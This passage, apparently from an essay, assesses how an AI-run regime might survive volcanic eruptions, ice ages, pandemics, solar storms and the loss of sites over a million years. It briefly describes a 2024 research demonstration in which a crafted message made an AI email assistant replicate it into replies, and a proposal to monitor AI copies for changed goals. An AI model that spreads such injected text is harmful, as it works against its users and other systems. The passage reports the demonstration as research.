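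After a super-eruption the shortfall would be smaller, because crops would still grow in many places. Politics might then matter as much as technology. Jehn and colleagues found that writers in this field often link survival to democracy, low inequality and local decision-making. Much of that evidence comes from human governments, and loyal AI officials might distribute food without corruption. But local independence seems to have helped societies through past disasters, and a regime that allowed none would lose that benefit.

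### Cooling or venting a magma chamber

A few researchers have asked whether engineers could prevent super-eruptions. In 2018 David Denkenberger and Robert Blair listed more than 60 possible interventions, including letting magma out through vents and adding weight to the rock above it.

Brian Wilcox and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed preventing an eruption at Yellowstone, in the western United States, by drilling into the hot rock around the magma chamber and pumping water through it under high pressure. The water would return at about 350 °C and could drive turbines, so the scheme might pay for itself. Yellowstone gives off roughly 6 gigawatts of heat, and the team estimated that removing about a third more would end the threat.

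The cooling would be extremely slow. Solidifying a kilogram of magma means removing about half a megajoule of heat, so solidifying the trillion tonnes that the smallest super-eruption ejects would mean removing 5 × 10²⁰ joules, close to a year of the world's energy use. At 2 extra gigawatts, this would take about 8,000 years, and longer in practice, because a chamber holds much more magma than it erupts and fresh heat keeps rising from below. A human government probably wouldn't finish such a project, but 8,000 years is less than 1% of the span that an AI-run regime is supposed to last. The regime would first need to know which volcanoes to treat, but if it prevented half of all super-eruptions, it could tolerate twice the risk of falling in each of the others.

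The work could also set off the eruption it was meant to prevent. Magma contains dissolved gas, which forms bubbles when the pressure drops, as in an opened bottle of fizzy drink. The bubbles push the magma upwards and may crack the rock above. Cooling the magma carries a similar risk, because crystals form and leave the gas concentrated in the remaining liquid. Drilling alone does not necessarily cause an eruption. In 2009 a team at Krafla in Iceland accidentally drilled into magma about 2 km down and no eruption followed, but that magma was not in a giant chamber close to erupting.

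*The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* (Mani, Cassidy and Sandberg, 2023) reports that past interventions show engineers can reach the channels that feed a volcano. In a conference abstract from the same year, Mani and colleagues judged volcano geoengineering too risky and uncertain to use soon, but argued for research into whether it could become safe.

Whoever controlled the wells could also use them as a threat. A breakaway group might claim that it could trigger an eruption, and the regime would have to take the claim seriously even if the group was bluffing. The threat would be most believable from a group that had little to lose or was based far from the volcano. But a cooling project that ran for thousands of years would gradually make any single volcano less useful for blackmail.

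### Ice ages and flood basalts

An ice age is far more destructive than a super-eruption, but a regime would have thousands of years to react. At the peak of the last one, about 20,000 years ago, ice up to 3 or 4 km thick covered Canada and Scandinavia, and the sea was about 120 metres lower than today. Ice that thick would scrape away any surface site beneath it. Farther south, harbours would end up many kilometres inland, and some rivers would dry up or change course.

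Stephen Barker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, without human influence, the next ice age would begin in about 10,000 years. In 2016, Andrey Ganopolski and colleagues had put its natural start about 50,000 years away. They also calculated that emissions of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, somewhat more than humanity has released so far, would delay it by at least 100,000 years. On either estimate, a regime would still face several ice ages in a million years unless it prevented them.

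Advancing ice would pose little danger to a regime that could move its sites. The sea rises fastest when ice ages end, and at the fastest known rate, about 4 metres a century, it would take 250 years to reach a site 10 metres above the shore. The regime would have replaced the machines there several times by then, and could put the replacements on higher ground. Moving people would be harder, because farmland and fresh water would shift across continents and the regime would have to decide who got the new land. Migration would also be difficult under a constitution that fixed borders or guaranteed particular groups their territory.

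Flood basalt eruptions pollute the air like other eruptions but can last as long as an ice age. The Siberian Traps, which erupted about 252 million years ago during the worst known mass extinction, poured out millions of cubic kilometres of lava over several hundred thousand years. Such eruptions come in pulses separated by quiet periods. Each pulse can release sulphur that cools the planet for some years, while carbon dioxide builds up and warms it for much longer. Iceland's Laki fissure produced a tiny example in 1783, erupting for eight months and causing famine and pollution that killed about a fifth of the island's people.

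No stockpile could cover an event of that length. A regime could conceivably store the 2,400 tonnes or so of enriched uranium that the modest site would need for 10,000 years. But the site's reactors, pumps and chips would wear out hundreds of times, and spare parts decay in storage too. The regime would have to keep mining and manufacturing throughout the event, in acid rain and a changing climate. But the lava would cover only one region, sunlight would return between pulses, and machines do not need healthy ecosystems. The chance of a flood basalt in a million years is only about 3 to 5%.

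### Controlling the climate

A regime might try to hold the climate steady rather than move its sites. Preventing an ice age looks fairly easy, since a moderate rise in carbon dioxide is enough. The gas stays in the air so long that the regime would only have to top it up occasionally, and little would change if a catastrophe stopped the work for a century.

Cooling the planet with artificial sulphate particles is much riskier, because the particles last only a year or two. Suppose a regime used them to hold back 2 °C of warming from greenhouse gases. If the flights that released them stopped, most of that warming would arrive within a decade or two, much faster than farms and forests could adapt. Researchers call this a termination shock. In 2013 Seth Baum and colleagues described how a war or pandemic could halt the flights, so that survivors would face rapid warming while still trying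 to recover from the first disaster.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied in 2018 that a government would have some months to restart the flights before temperatures rose much, and could keep spare aircraft in several countries. That would cover an ordinary breakdown but not the loss of most of the regime's industry. After a super-eruption, the volcano's own particles would keep the planet unusually cold for a few years, even without the flights. The planet would then warm rapidly as the particles cleared. Machines could probably withstand the change, but a hungry human population might not. A regime would be safer removing the greenhouse gases, because it could stop that work at any time without the climate rebounding.

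### How much warning a regime would get

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects technology to make almost every environmental risk predictable. AI has already improved weather forecasts. GenCast, an AI model that Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, forecasts up to 15 days ahead. It beat the leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 measures and also predicted the tracks of tropical storms more accurately.

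Eruption forecasts are unreliable. Volcanologists watch for small earthquakes, swelling ground and changes in escaping gas. These signs gave enough warning at Pinatubo in 1991 to evacuate tens of thousands of people, but Mount Ontake in Japan killed more than 60 hikers in 2014 with almost no warning. False alarms also occur. In the early 1980s the ground at Campi Flegrei, near Naples, rose by almost 2 metres and the authorities moved about 40,000 people out of Pozzuoli, but no eruption followed.

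AI will find it hard to forecast super-eruptions as well as it forecasts weather. GenCast, an AI weather model, learned from 40 years of global weather records, and its developers could check its forecasts against what happened next. Nobody has instrument records of the build-up to even one super-eruption, since the last was 25,300 years ago. A regime would have to wait about 170,000 years on average to record ten. It could learn something from smaller eruptions, but a giant magma chamber might behave differently from a small one.

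A super-eruption might give only months of warning. In 2016 Guilherme Gualda and Stephen Sutton studied quartz crystals from one that occurred in California about 760,000 years ago. The crystals' outer rims had mostly grown in less than a year, which suggests that the magma started to lose pressure only months before it erupted. A regime that recognised the signs could not stop the eruption, but it could use those months to fill its fuel tanks, fit air filters and move machines away from the ashfall.

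## How pandemics harm people and solar storms harm machines

Most pandemics would pose little threat to a regime that had replaced its soldiers, officials and engineers with AI systems. But such a regime would depend far more on power supplies and electronics, which solar storms can damage. The harm from disease would depend on the role the regime left for people, and the harm from solar storms would depend on where its sites got their power and how long each could work alone.

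### Pandemics under three kinds of regime

Forethought's claim that pandemics would not threaten an AI civilisation is convincing only for a regime in which people have no role at all. A pandemic might even make such a regime safer by leaving fewer people to rebel. But if human crews still ran the only factory that made a certain chip, their illness could cause shortages at every site.

A regime in which human rulers command AI forces is more vulnerable because its rulers can fall ill. The machines would keep working, but they would need a clear rule for whose orders to follow. Pandemics would rarely cause a change of ruler. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 1% to 5% of the world's people. If a ruler had a 2% chance of dying in each of the 1,140 such pandemics expected in a million years, about 23 rulers would die this way, while reigns of 30 years would bring about 33,000 successions.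 The greater danger is that a ruler and all the chosen heirs probably live and meet together. A pandemic could kill them all within weeks and start a dispute over the succession.

Human rulers served by robots could protect themselves from pandemics better than past rulers did. Robots could bring their food and guard their doors, so a small court could isolate itself for years. A disease that spreads before it causes symptoms might still get in before anyone closed the doors. A court that stayed isolated for generations would also have little immunity to the diseases outside, like the Aztecs when smallpox arrived.

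When a regime's goals require a living population, their wording largely determines whether a pandemic can defeat them. Natural pandemics will almost never defeat a goal that only requires humanity to survive, but a regime whose constitution promises to protect every citizen will fall short in every severe pandemic. The regime survives that failure if it keeps pursuing the same goal, though the emergency might change the goal.

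Forethought describes an institution that aims to keep power, obey a population's wishes and avoid interfering with what that population thinks and does. A new technology could make people want to replace the institution, which would have to give up one of these aims. A pandemic could force a similar choice. If people refused to stay in quarantine, the AI systems would have to let many of them die or confine them against their will. A regime that chose confinement and kept it up for a thousand years in case of another disease would have abandoned part of its constitution without a rebellion.

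### How far AI speeds up the response to disease

Forethought also expects future technology to make pandemics much easier to contain. AI already helps, but often with steps that were already fairly quick. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an automated system that scans news and social media, flagged pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Human experts at ProMED, an outbreak-reporting network, sent out a fuller warning about half an hour later, according to the Associated Press (2020). The virus had probably been spreading for weeks by then. Health services would have needed to test more patients to catch it sooner, and reading reports faster could not have replaced those tests.

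Vaccines have a similar bottleneck. In January 2020 Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. Regulators authorised it 11 months later, after trials on some 30,000 people. An AI that produced the design instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time. It could save far more time with a virus such as HIV, for which researchers have spent decades looking for a vaccine design that works.

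AI has done more for the early search for drugs. In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules and used it to find halicin, which kills several drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and in mice. In 2025 Insilico Medicine reported promising results from a 71-patient trial of rentosertib, a drug it had designed with AI. But rentosertib treats lung scarring, not an infection, and took years to reach that trial. Forethought's expectation is reasonable, because a long-lived regime could stockpile drugs and vaccines against whole families of viruses. Current evidence supports only part of it.

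All this concerns natural pandemics. The historical record cannot show how often someone would release an engineered one, and an attacker could choose the time and place or release several diseases one after another. The same AI tools that help design vaccines might also help an attacker. Forethought's answer to deliberate computer viruses is to stop anyone from making them, and a regime with enough surveillance could try the same with diseases. Of the three regimes, only the one without a human role could tolerate failure at this.

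### Whether software could have an epidemic of its own

As Forethought argues, error correction makes a software fault very unlikely to evolve by accident into something that can copy itself like a biological disease.

Suppose a stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the answer is wrong only when at least two copies fail, which has a chance of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 10¹⁷. Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step on several pieces of hardware. The amount of hardware needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps to keep the overall error rate steady, so even very long calculations remain practical.

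However, comparing copies cannot reveal a mistake in the original. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The computers had received the update exactly as the company wrote it, so error correction would not have detected the fault.

A fault can also spread between machines without copying itself. In January 1990, a switch in AT&T's American long-distance network shut down briefly, then signalled to its neighbours that it was working again. Because of a bug, those signals crashed the neighbours, which sent out the same signals when they recovered. All 114 switches ran the same software, so the fault could spread throughout the network, and about half of all calls failed for nine hours.

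AI systems might also infect one another through what they write. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi wrote a message that made an AI email assistant copy it into replies, spreading it to other assistants. They did this on purpose, but a persuasive mistake might spread by accident, even if every bit is stored correctly.

Forethought proposes testing new information on a few copies of an AI before giving it to the rest. Supervisors could also monitor a system's internal computations for signs of changed goals, without seeing the information that changed them. If some of the testers went wrong too, the others could raise the alarm and reset them all. This would defend well against faults that systems develop later, but not against a fault in the original version, because every reset would bring it back.

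### How solar storms reach machines

The Sun sometimes throws off a huge cloud of magnetised gas, called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field creates a voltage along the ground. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026) puts the local peak in an extreme storm in Britain at more than 20 volts per kilometre. A field of 20 volts per kilometre would produce only 0.0002 volts across a chip 1 cm wide, but 10,000 volts along a 500 km power line.

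This voltage can drive hundreds of amps through the transformers that connect the line to the rest of the grid. Transformers are designed for current that reverses 100 or 120 times a second, but the storm's current changes so slowly that it can magnetise a transformer's iron core to its limit. The magnetic field then leaks out of the core, heats the surrounding metal and may burn the insulation.

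Eruptions on the Sun can also fire protons towards the Earth at close to the speed of light. The most energetic ones hit air molecules and produce showers of neutrons. A neutron that hits a chip can flip a stored bit, and in high-voltage equipment it can destroy the component. Hapgood and colleagues estimate that a once-in-1,000-years particle storm would raise radiation at ground level about 1,000-fold in London and 5,000-fold in northern Scotland. Such storms last up to 12 hours, so even if radiation stayed at its peak throughout, a computer in London would receive about 16 months' worth of normal neutron exposure.

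### The largest known storms

The table measures magnetic storms by how far they weakened the Earth's magnetic field near the equator, and particle storms by the number of high-energy protons that arrived.

| Storm | Type | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| March 1989 | Magnetic | 589 nanoteslas |
| Carrington event, September 1859 | Magnetic | 850–1,050 nanoteslas |
| 774 CE | Particle | 12 billion protons per square centimetre |
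| 12,350 BCE | Particle | 14 billion protons per square centimetre |

The Carrington event, the strongest magnetic storm on record, caused sparks and fires in telegraph offices. Hapgood and colleagues cite estimates that a storm of this size has a 3% to 12% chance of occurring in any decade, which implies thousands of such storms in a million years. The Carrington event left no trace in the records that reveal ancient particle storms, so a severe magnetic storm can occur without an extreme particle storm.

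Scientists discovered the storm of 774 CE in 2012, when they found about 1.2% more radiocarbon than expected in a ring of a Japanese cedar. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026) explains that even this small rise implies a burst of radiocarbon nearly four times a normal year's production. The storm of 12,350 BCE was over 500 times as intense as the largest particle storm of the satellite era, in 2005, according to *The most extreme solar storm hit Earth in 12350 BC* (2025). It was probably about 18% stronger than the one in 774, though that difference is within the margin of error.

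These sizes may be too large for a single storm. *Radiation doses during extreme solar energetic particle events*, by Dalla, Herbst and colleagues (2026), warns that several smaller storms close together could have produced one spike. If each spike did come from one storm, they estimate that the radiation could have killed astronauts in deep space and that the largest storms might have caused acute radiation sickness in anyone flying over the poles, although people on the ground noticed nothing.

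### Superflares on other stars

Solar storms often begin with a flare, a sudden burst of light and X-rays. Other stars produce much larger flares, called superflares. *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues, 2024) examined four years of brightness measurements from the Kepler space telescope for 56,450 Sun-like stars, about 220,000 years of observation in all. The study's software looked for sudden brightening in at least two consecutive half-hour measurements, then checked the images to see whether the light came from that star or a neighbour.

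Astronomers found 2,889 flares on 2,527 stars. Flares of more than 10²⁷ joules, over ten times the energy of any solar flare in the space age, occurred about once a century per star. Earlier studies had found far lower rates, partly because they left out stars whose rotation period was unknown. That excluded many of the stars most like the Sun, because the Sun's own rotation would be hard to measure from a distance.

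The researchers concede that the stars that flared may differ from the Sun in some way they did not detect. About 30% of the flaring stars have a companion star, which might trigger the flares or emit them itself. Some stars also seem much more prone to flares than others. If all the stars were equally likely to flare, chance would have produced about 73 repeat flares on stars that had already flared, but there were 362. Part of the gap may be because flares are easier to detect on some stars.

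*Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025) argues that the Sun's superflare rate is far below that of the Kepler stars, since even the storm of 774 falls short of a superflare. One estimate based on the Sun's own smaller flares, in the 2024 study, implies a superflare about every 240 years, while another such estimate, which Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin cite, puts them at least a million years apart.

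This uncertainty matters less for machines on the ground than it might seem. A flare of 10²⁷ joules releases only as much energy as the Sun gives off in 2.6 seconds, so it would not noticeably heat the Earth. The main danger would come from the particles and gas that might accompany the flare, but simulations of active stars suggest that strong magnetic fields can hold the gas back during the largest flares.

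### Grids, satellites, cables and data centres

Power grids are the most obvious weak point. Research in *AGU Advances* (2026), which Sidder summarised for Eos, estimated that a once-in-250-years magnetic storm would cut off power to up to 5 million Americans, about 1.5% of the population. Over a million years, a regime would face much larger storms. Repairs could be slow. Davis (2024) notes in *Why didn’t data center operators notice the 2024 solar storms?* that a new high-voltage transformer normally takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Only a handful of companies make them, and the storm might cut off power to their factories too.

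Satellites have no atmosphere to protect them. Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin think a particle storm like the one in 774 could destroy almost all satellites at once, except perhaps those in low orbits near the equator. Magnetic storms also heat the upper atmosphere, which swells and drags satellites down. In February 2022 a fairly weak storm brought down 38 newly launched Starlink satellites. After an extreme storm, a regime might lose satellite navigation, precise time signals and the spacecraft that give warning of the next storm.

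Undersea internet cables are sturdier. Magnetic storms do not affect the light in their glass fibres, but they can induce a voltage in the copper conductor that powers the amplifiers along the route. Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues (2022), in *Solar storms and submarine internet cables*, measured voltage changes in four ocean cables and concluded that even a Carrington-sized storm would not damage long cables. All of them worked for Google, and they extrapolated from weaker storms. Hapgood and colleagues are more cautious. A storm in 1958 induced 2,650 volts in a cable between Scotland and Newfoundland, and they advise planning for 3,000 volts. But they think some earlier warnings exaggerated the danger by assuming that cables would carry as much current as power lines.

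The internet could still fail on land. An earlier study estimated that about 40% of most kinds of internet equipment was at risk, counting only equipment at high latitudes. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023) found that a much larger share would become unreachable if every grid that extended into those latitudes failed. Much of California's equipment, for example, is at lower latitudes but depends on a grid that extends into the higher ones.

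Davis found no sign that the strong magnetic storms of May and October 2024 disrupted any data centre. But the Carrington event was two to four times as intense as anything in 2024, and most data centres store enough fuel for 12 hours to a few days. Particle storms are a separate danger. The insurer Lloyd's warns that an extreme storm could corrupt data and cause memory faults. The UK National Audit Office's *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026) reports that the possible scale of such errors in digital systems is not well understood.

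### What shielding and separate power would fix

A regime could avoid most of the danger from induced currents by giving each site its own power station and no connection to the wider grid, which engineers call islanded power. Magnetic storms induce these currents mainly in long power lines, which such a site would not have. A site could instead stay on the grid and disconnect when a storm approached, but a storm's strength is hard to forecast. According to the National Audit Office, forecasters can give 18 hours to four days' warning of a magnetic storm but can judge its strength accurately only about half an hour ahead. AI operators could probably react in time, though with some false alarms.

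Thick concrete or rock can shield machines from neutrons, but islanded power and thin metal cases can't. Very roughly, every 1.5 to 2 metres of concrete cuts the number of neutrons tenfold, so about 5 or 6 metres would offset a 1,000-fold increase. Reactors need particular care because neutrons could disrupt their electronic controls or destroy high-voltage parts. Forethought suggests nuclear power for surviving years without sunlight, so a regime that followed this advice would have to protect its reactors against both kinds of catastrophe.

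Error correction would still work during a particle storm, though less well. The storm would raise the error rate everywhere, but each neutron would still strike at random. If the chance of a wrong bit rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the failure rate with three copies would rise a millionfold, to 3 in a million. With five copies, it would be about 1 in 100 million. Extra copies cannot repair a burnt-out component, so each site would also need spare parts in a shielded store.

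A planet-wide storm would hit every surface site within a few days, so there might be no undamaged region to send power equipment and parts. Spreading sites out gives only partial protection. Sites near the equator normally receive fewer particles because the Earth's magnetic field deflects them, but Hapgood and colleagues warn that a simultaneous magnetic storm could expose low latitudes too. Several times in a million years, the magnetic field also weakens greatly for a few thousand years, long enough for several extreme particle storms to strike.

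If solar storms were the only hazard, a regime would need to keep its risk of collapse in each extreme particle storm below about 1 in 4,700. This looks achievable with buried sites, separate power and stores of spare parts, but a design flaw shared by all the sites could make them all fail. The sites might also lose contact with one another for months, so each would have to keep order in its own region without instructions.

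### Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts

Exploding stars, or supernovae, threaten life mainly by damaging the ozone layer, which blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Their radiation breaks up nitrogen and oxygen in the upper air, and the fragments form nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone. *Ozone Depletion from Nearby Supernovae* calculates that a supernova must be within about 8 parsecs, or 26 light years, to double the harmful ultraviolet light at the surface. *The evidence for and against astronomical impacts on climate change* (2009) roughly estimates one supernova within 10 parsecs every 240 million years, which implies about one within 8 parsecs every 470 million years.

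A gamma-ray burst, a narrow beam of radiation from certain dying stars or colliding stellar remnants, is dangerous from much farther away. Brian Thomas (2009) found in *Gamma-Ray Bursts as a Threat to Life on Earth* that a burst within a few thousand parsecs would quickly destroy much of the ozone layer. It would also create nitrogen dioxide, a brown gas that would dim sunlight and might cool the planet. The ozone would recover in about a decade, according to *Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts in Earth's Biosphere* (2009).

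Researchers have studied how gamma-ray bursts affect living things far more than how they affect electronics. The atmosphere would stop nearly all the gamma rays, so computers on the ground should survive, but satellites facing the burst might not. The extra ultraviolet light would make outdoor plastics and cable insulation brittle sooner, but robots could repair the damage. Particles from a nearby supernova could also cause more computer errors for thousands of years, so the regime would need permanent shielding.

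## Backup sites and rebuilding after a loss

An AI-run regime could survive losing a site if another site remained to rebuild it. In theory, five sites could outlast local disasters for a million years, if the regime rebuilt quickly and no single cause could destroy all five at once. Both conditions are hard to meet. Data is easy to copy, but a regime also needs working machines, and the most advanced chips now come mainly from one company in Taiwan.

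### Why a few copies can last so long

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, asked how many copies of something its owner would need to preserve it forever. Suppose disasters destroy any given copy with probability μ each year. If the copies fail independently and the owner immediately replaces a lost copy from a survivor, the owner loses everything only when all N copies fail in the same year, which has probability μᴺ. If μ is 1%, the chance is one in a million a year with three copies and one in a trillion with six.

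A fixed number of copies only postpones the end. If N(t) is the number of copies in year t, the chance of lasting for ever is

P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

When N never changes, every factor is the same number below 1, and the product shrinks to zero. It stays above zero if N grows fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that very slow growth is enough:

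N(t) = logₐ(t), with 1 < a < 1/μ

The owner adds one copy each time the age of the collection grows by a factor of a, where a is smaller than 1/μ. The risk in year t is tᵇ, where b = log μ / log a. Since b is below −1, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, as the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … does. If a were larger than 1/μ, the total would have no limit and the owner would eventually lose everything.

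For example, suppose μ is 1% and a regime starts with three copies, adding one each time its age grows tenfold. Its risk of total loss is 9 in a million over the first nine years and 0.9 in a million over the next 90, and each later period adds a tenth as much risk as the one before. The total risk over all time is 1 in 100,000, and after a million years the regime would have nine copies.

A fixed number of copies is enough for a regime that needs to last only a million years. It would have a 63% chance of losing every copy in that time if it kept three, but a 0.01% chance if it kept five.

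### How quickly the regime must rebuild

Sandberg and Armstrong assume that copying takes much less time than the usual gap between disasters, which is reasonable for data. Forethought cites a calculation by Finnveden of the storage needed to preserve a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. If a site stores every bit five times and resets each group of five copies to its majority value once a day, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of lasting that long without an error.

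Finnveden then supposes that the regime has five such sites, to cover larger accidents such as an earthquake that wrecks the computers. Each site has a 0.1% chance of loss per day, and the regime replaces a lost site within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 0.001⁵, or one in a thousand trillion. A billion years contains 365 billion days, so the expected number of total losses is 0.000365, and the chance of avoiding one is 99.96%.

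The loss rate is pessimistic, since each site would fail about once every three years. The repair time is extremely optimistic for anything except data. Finnveden acknowledges that the scheme needs a functioning civilisation to supply electricity and new hardware.

If rebuilding a site took ten years instead of a day, the same five sites would not protect the regime for long. An average site would work for 1,000 days and then be down for 3,650, so it would be down 78.5% of the time. If somebody outside the regime kept rebuilding the sites, all five would be down together 0.785⁵, or about 30%, of the time. Without outside help, the regime would end the first time all five were down, after about nine years on average.

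Sturdier sites might each fail only once in 1,000 years. If the regime still took ten years to rebuild one, each site would be down about 1% of the time. To lose everything, the regime would have to lose one site while the other four were already down. Any of the five could be the last to fail, so the yearly chance is 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.001, or 5 in 100 billion. Over a million years that comes to about 0.005%.

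The table gives the chance of losing every site within a million years, if each site fails independently once in 1,000 years on average.

| Time to rebuild a site | 3 sites | 5 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3% | 1 in 200 million | effectively zero |
| 10 years | 25% | 0.005% | effectively zero |
| 100 years | effectively certain | 26% | 0.0004% |

These figures apply only if the regime can rebuild several sites at once. If it could rebuild only one at a time, the chance with five sites and a ten-year rebuild would rise from 0.005% to about 0.1%. A lone surviving site might well be able to rebuild only one at a time, since it would have to supply robots and parts for the other four while keeping itself running.

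### Causes that destroy every site together

A common-mode failure is a single cause that disables all copies or sites. Suppose that one such event occurs every million years on average and destroys all five sites. The chance of total loss within a million years then rises from 0.005% to about 63%. Adding more sites would not help, because the same event would destroy a hundred sites too. For a 90% chance of the regime lasting a million years, such events would have to occur no more than once every 9.5 million years on average.

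Shared failures can account for most of the risk of total loss even when they are a tiny fraction of all failures. In a million years each site would fail about 1,000 times for local reasons. An average of one shared failure over the same period would raise the risk of total loss from negligible to more likely than not. Complete failure records from 100,000 years would probably include no shared failure.

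Sandberg and Armstrong show that partly shared risks are manageable. In their simplest example, a fraction r of the copies always survive or perish together, while the rest fail independently. If μ is the risk of losing a single copy, the risk of losing all M copies is μ raised to the power 1 + (1 − r)M. When half the copies survive or perish together, eight copies are as safe as five independent ones. Even if the owner had to square the number of copies to make up for shared risks, the collection would grow very slowly. But if some risk to the whole collection never falls towards zero, no number of copies can make the collection last for ever.

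Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode failures, in which one cause affects many copies, to dominate in practice. Some would come from inside the regime, for example if the system that detects lost copies broke down or replaced them with faulty ones. They suggest having several independent systems to manage the copies, and further systems to replace faulty managers, but concede that this structure might introduce new faults. It also offers no protection against outside causes that reach every site, as an extreme solar storm could. Putting the sites farther apart would protect against some of those causes, but not against a software fault they all shared.

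### Lessons from long-term data storage

Engineers who store data for decades have found that the most dangerous faults are often those that nobody notices. In 2006 Mary Baker and colleagues modelled data on a pair of disks, each holding the same files. Their model includes latent faults, which damage data without any warning until someone tries to read it. If each disk develops a latent fault every M hours on average, and it takes D hours to find and repair one, the average time until both copies are bad is

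T = αM²/D

where α is 1 if the disks fail independently and smaller if one fault makes another more likely. Baker and colleagues took M to be 280,000 hours, or 32 years. If nobody checks the disks, the data lasts only about 32 years on average, because a fault on one disk goes unrepaired until the other fails. Checking three times a year cuts D to about 1,460 hours and raises the average to about 6,100 years. If the first fault makes a second one ten times as likely, α is 0.1 and the average falls back to about 610 years.

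A backup site could have a reactor that won't start or a store of chips that no longer work, and the regime might discover this only when it needed them. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the wrong database. The company then found that none of its five backup methods was working properly. It recovered most of the data only because an engineer had happened to make a copy by hand six hours earlier.

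Governments have made the simpler mistake of keeping data at only one site. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon shut down more than 600 government systems and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that were stored nowhere else.

In *Bit Preservation*, Rosenthal (2010) reduces what engineers know to three rules: make more copies, make them more independent and check them more often. Rosenthal, who worked with Baker on the 2006 model, doubts that anyone can prove a storage system will last for a very long time. Sun Microsystems, for example, advertised that one of its storage systems would last an average of 2.4 million years before losing data. Such an average can hide early failures. It would still be 2.4 million years if, out of ten systems, three lost data in their first year, four lasted 2.4 million years and three lasted 4.8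 million.

Sun also could not have tested the figure, because someone who watched 200,000 of the systems for ten years each should expect to see less than one loss. Figures like Sun's come from models, and Rosenthal found that a leading one assumed that disks fail independently and software has no bugs. Measurements of real systems contradict both assumptions, so such models give only a minimum rate of loss. The 0.005% risk for five sites comes from an equally simple model, so the same caution applies.

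Human error reportedly caused three quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years. AI operators might make fewer mistakes, but if they were identical, they could all make the same one.

Regular drills can uncover some hidden faults. Meta (2026) described a test programme called Instantaneous PowerLoss Storm, which checks that its services can withstand a data centre losing power without notice. A regime could go further by shutting down a whole site and rebuilding it with supplies from another. It could not safely rehearse the loss of all its sites, so its defences against common-mode failure would remain partly untested.

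### From stored data to a working regime

Forethought's argument for spreading copies across the Earth is much stronger for data and software than for the equipment a regime would need for rebuilding. A cable can carry a copy of an AI system to a backup site in hours, but not a reactor or a chip factory.

Restarting the regime's systems from stored copies after the running ones are lost also requires some equipment that still works. Many power stations need electricity from outside before they can start. If every running site lost power, the copies in a vault would be unusable unless the vault also had a small computer and a robot with their own long-lasting power supply. Those would have to work on the first attempt, perhaps after thousands of years in storage.

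In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. At first it would have to maintain the power supply and buildings that its chips depended on. Later it would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, turn them into chips and build new power stations. No AI systems can do this today.

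A regime would need less than this in one respect, because it would only have to replace its machines, not increase their number. But it would need several sites that could each replace its machines alone, since sites that depend on one another for parts can fail together.

| Need | What a self-sufficient site must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Run, refuel and eventually replace its power stations | Pumps, turbines and transformers wear out within decades |
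| Mining | Obtain silicon, copper, iron and many rarer elements | The ores lie far apart |
| Chemicals | Make very pure gases, acids and plastics | Tiny impurities can ruin chips |
| Chip fabrication | Grow silicon crystals, print circuits on them and test the results | The machines are among the most complex ever built |
| Robots | Do all the physical work, including repairing other robots | Motors, sensors and hands wear out |

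Because mines are far apart, a self-sufficient "site" would be an industrial region, and possibly a whole continent. It might also have many weak points. Suppose its supply chain has 20 essential stages, each in a single place that a disaster destroys once in 1,000 years on average. The chain would then break every 50 years on average. A region could reduce this risk by keeping stocks of parts and recycling metal from broken machines.

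After a catastrophe, a surviving AI system with a few robots could collect solar panels, chips and motors from abandoned buildings, and use each chip to run another AI system. Scavenging might keep a small group going for decades without a factory. But the supply would run out, and a particle storm or a war could ruin much of it first.

### How concentrated chip-making and data centres are

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, produces more than 90% of the most advanced chips for AI, according to the German broadcaster DW. Its share of the whole contract chip-making market rose to a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reported. TSMC was then using all its capacity for 3- and 5-nanometre chips, so it could have done little to replace the output of a lost factory.

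Some chip production is moving out of Taiwan. TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Kumamoto, Japan, at a cost of about $17 billion. Evertiq published an earlier projection that Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chip-making capacity would fall from 68% in 2023 to 60% in 2027.

New chip factories may still depend on the same places as existing ones. TSMC has promised five more factories in Arizona, but Haver Analytics notes that the company's leading research, trial runs and know-how for its most advanced chips remain in Taiwan. Every advanced chip factory also needs lithography machines from ASML, which print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, based in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes machines this precise.

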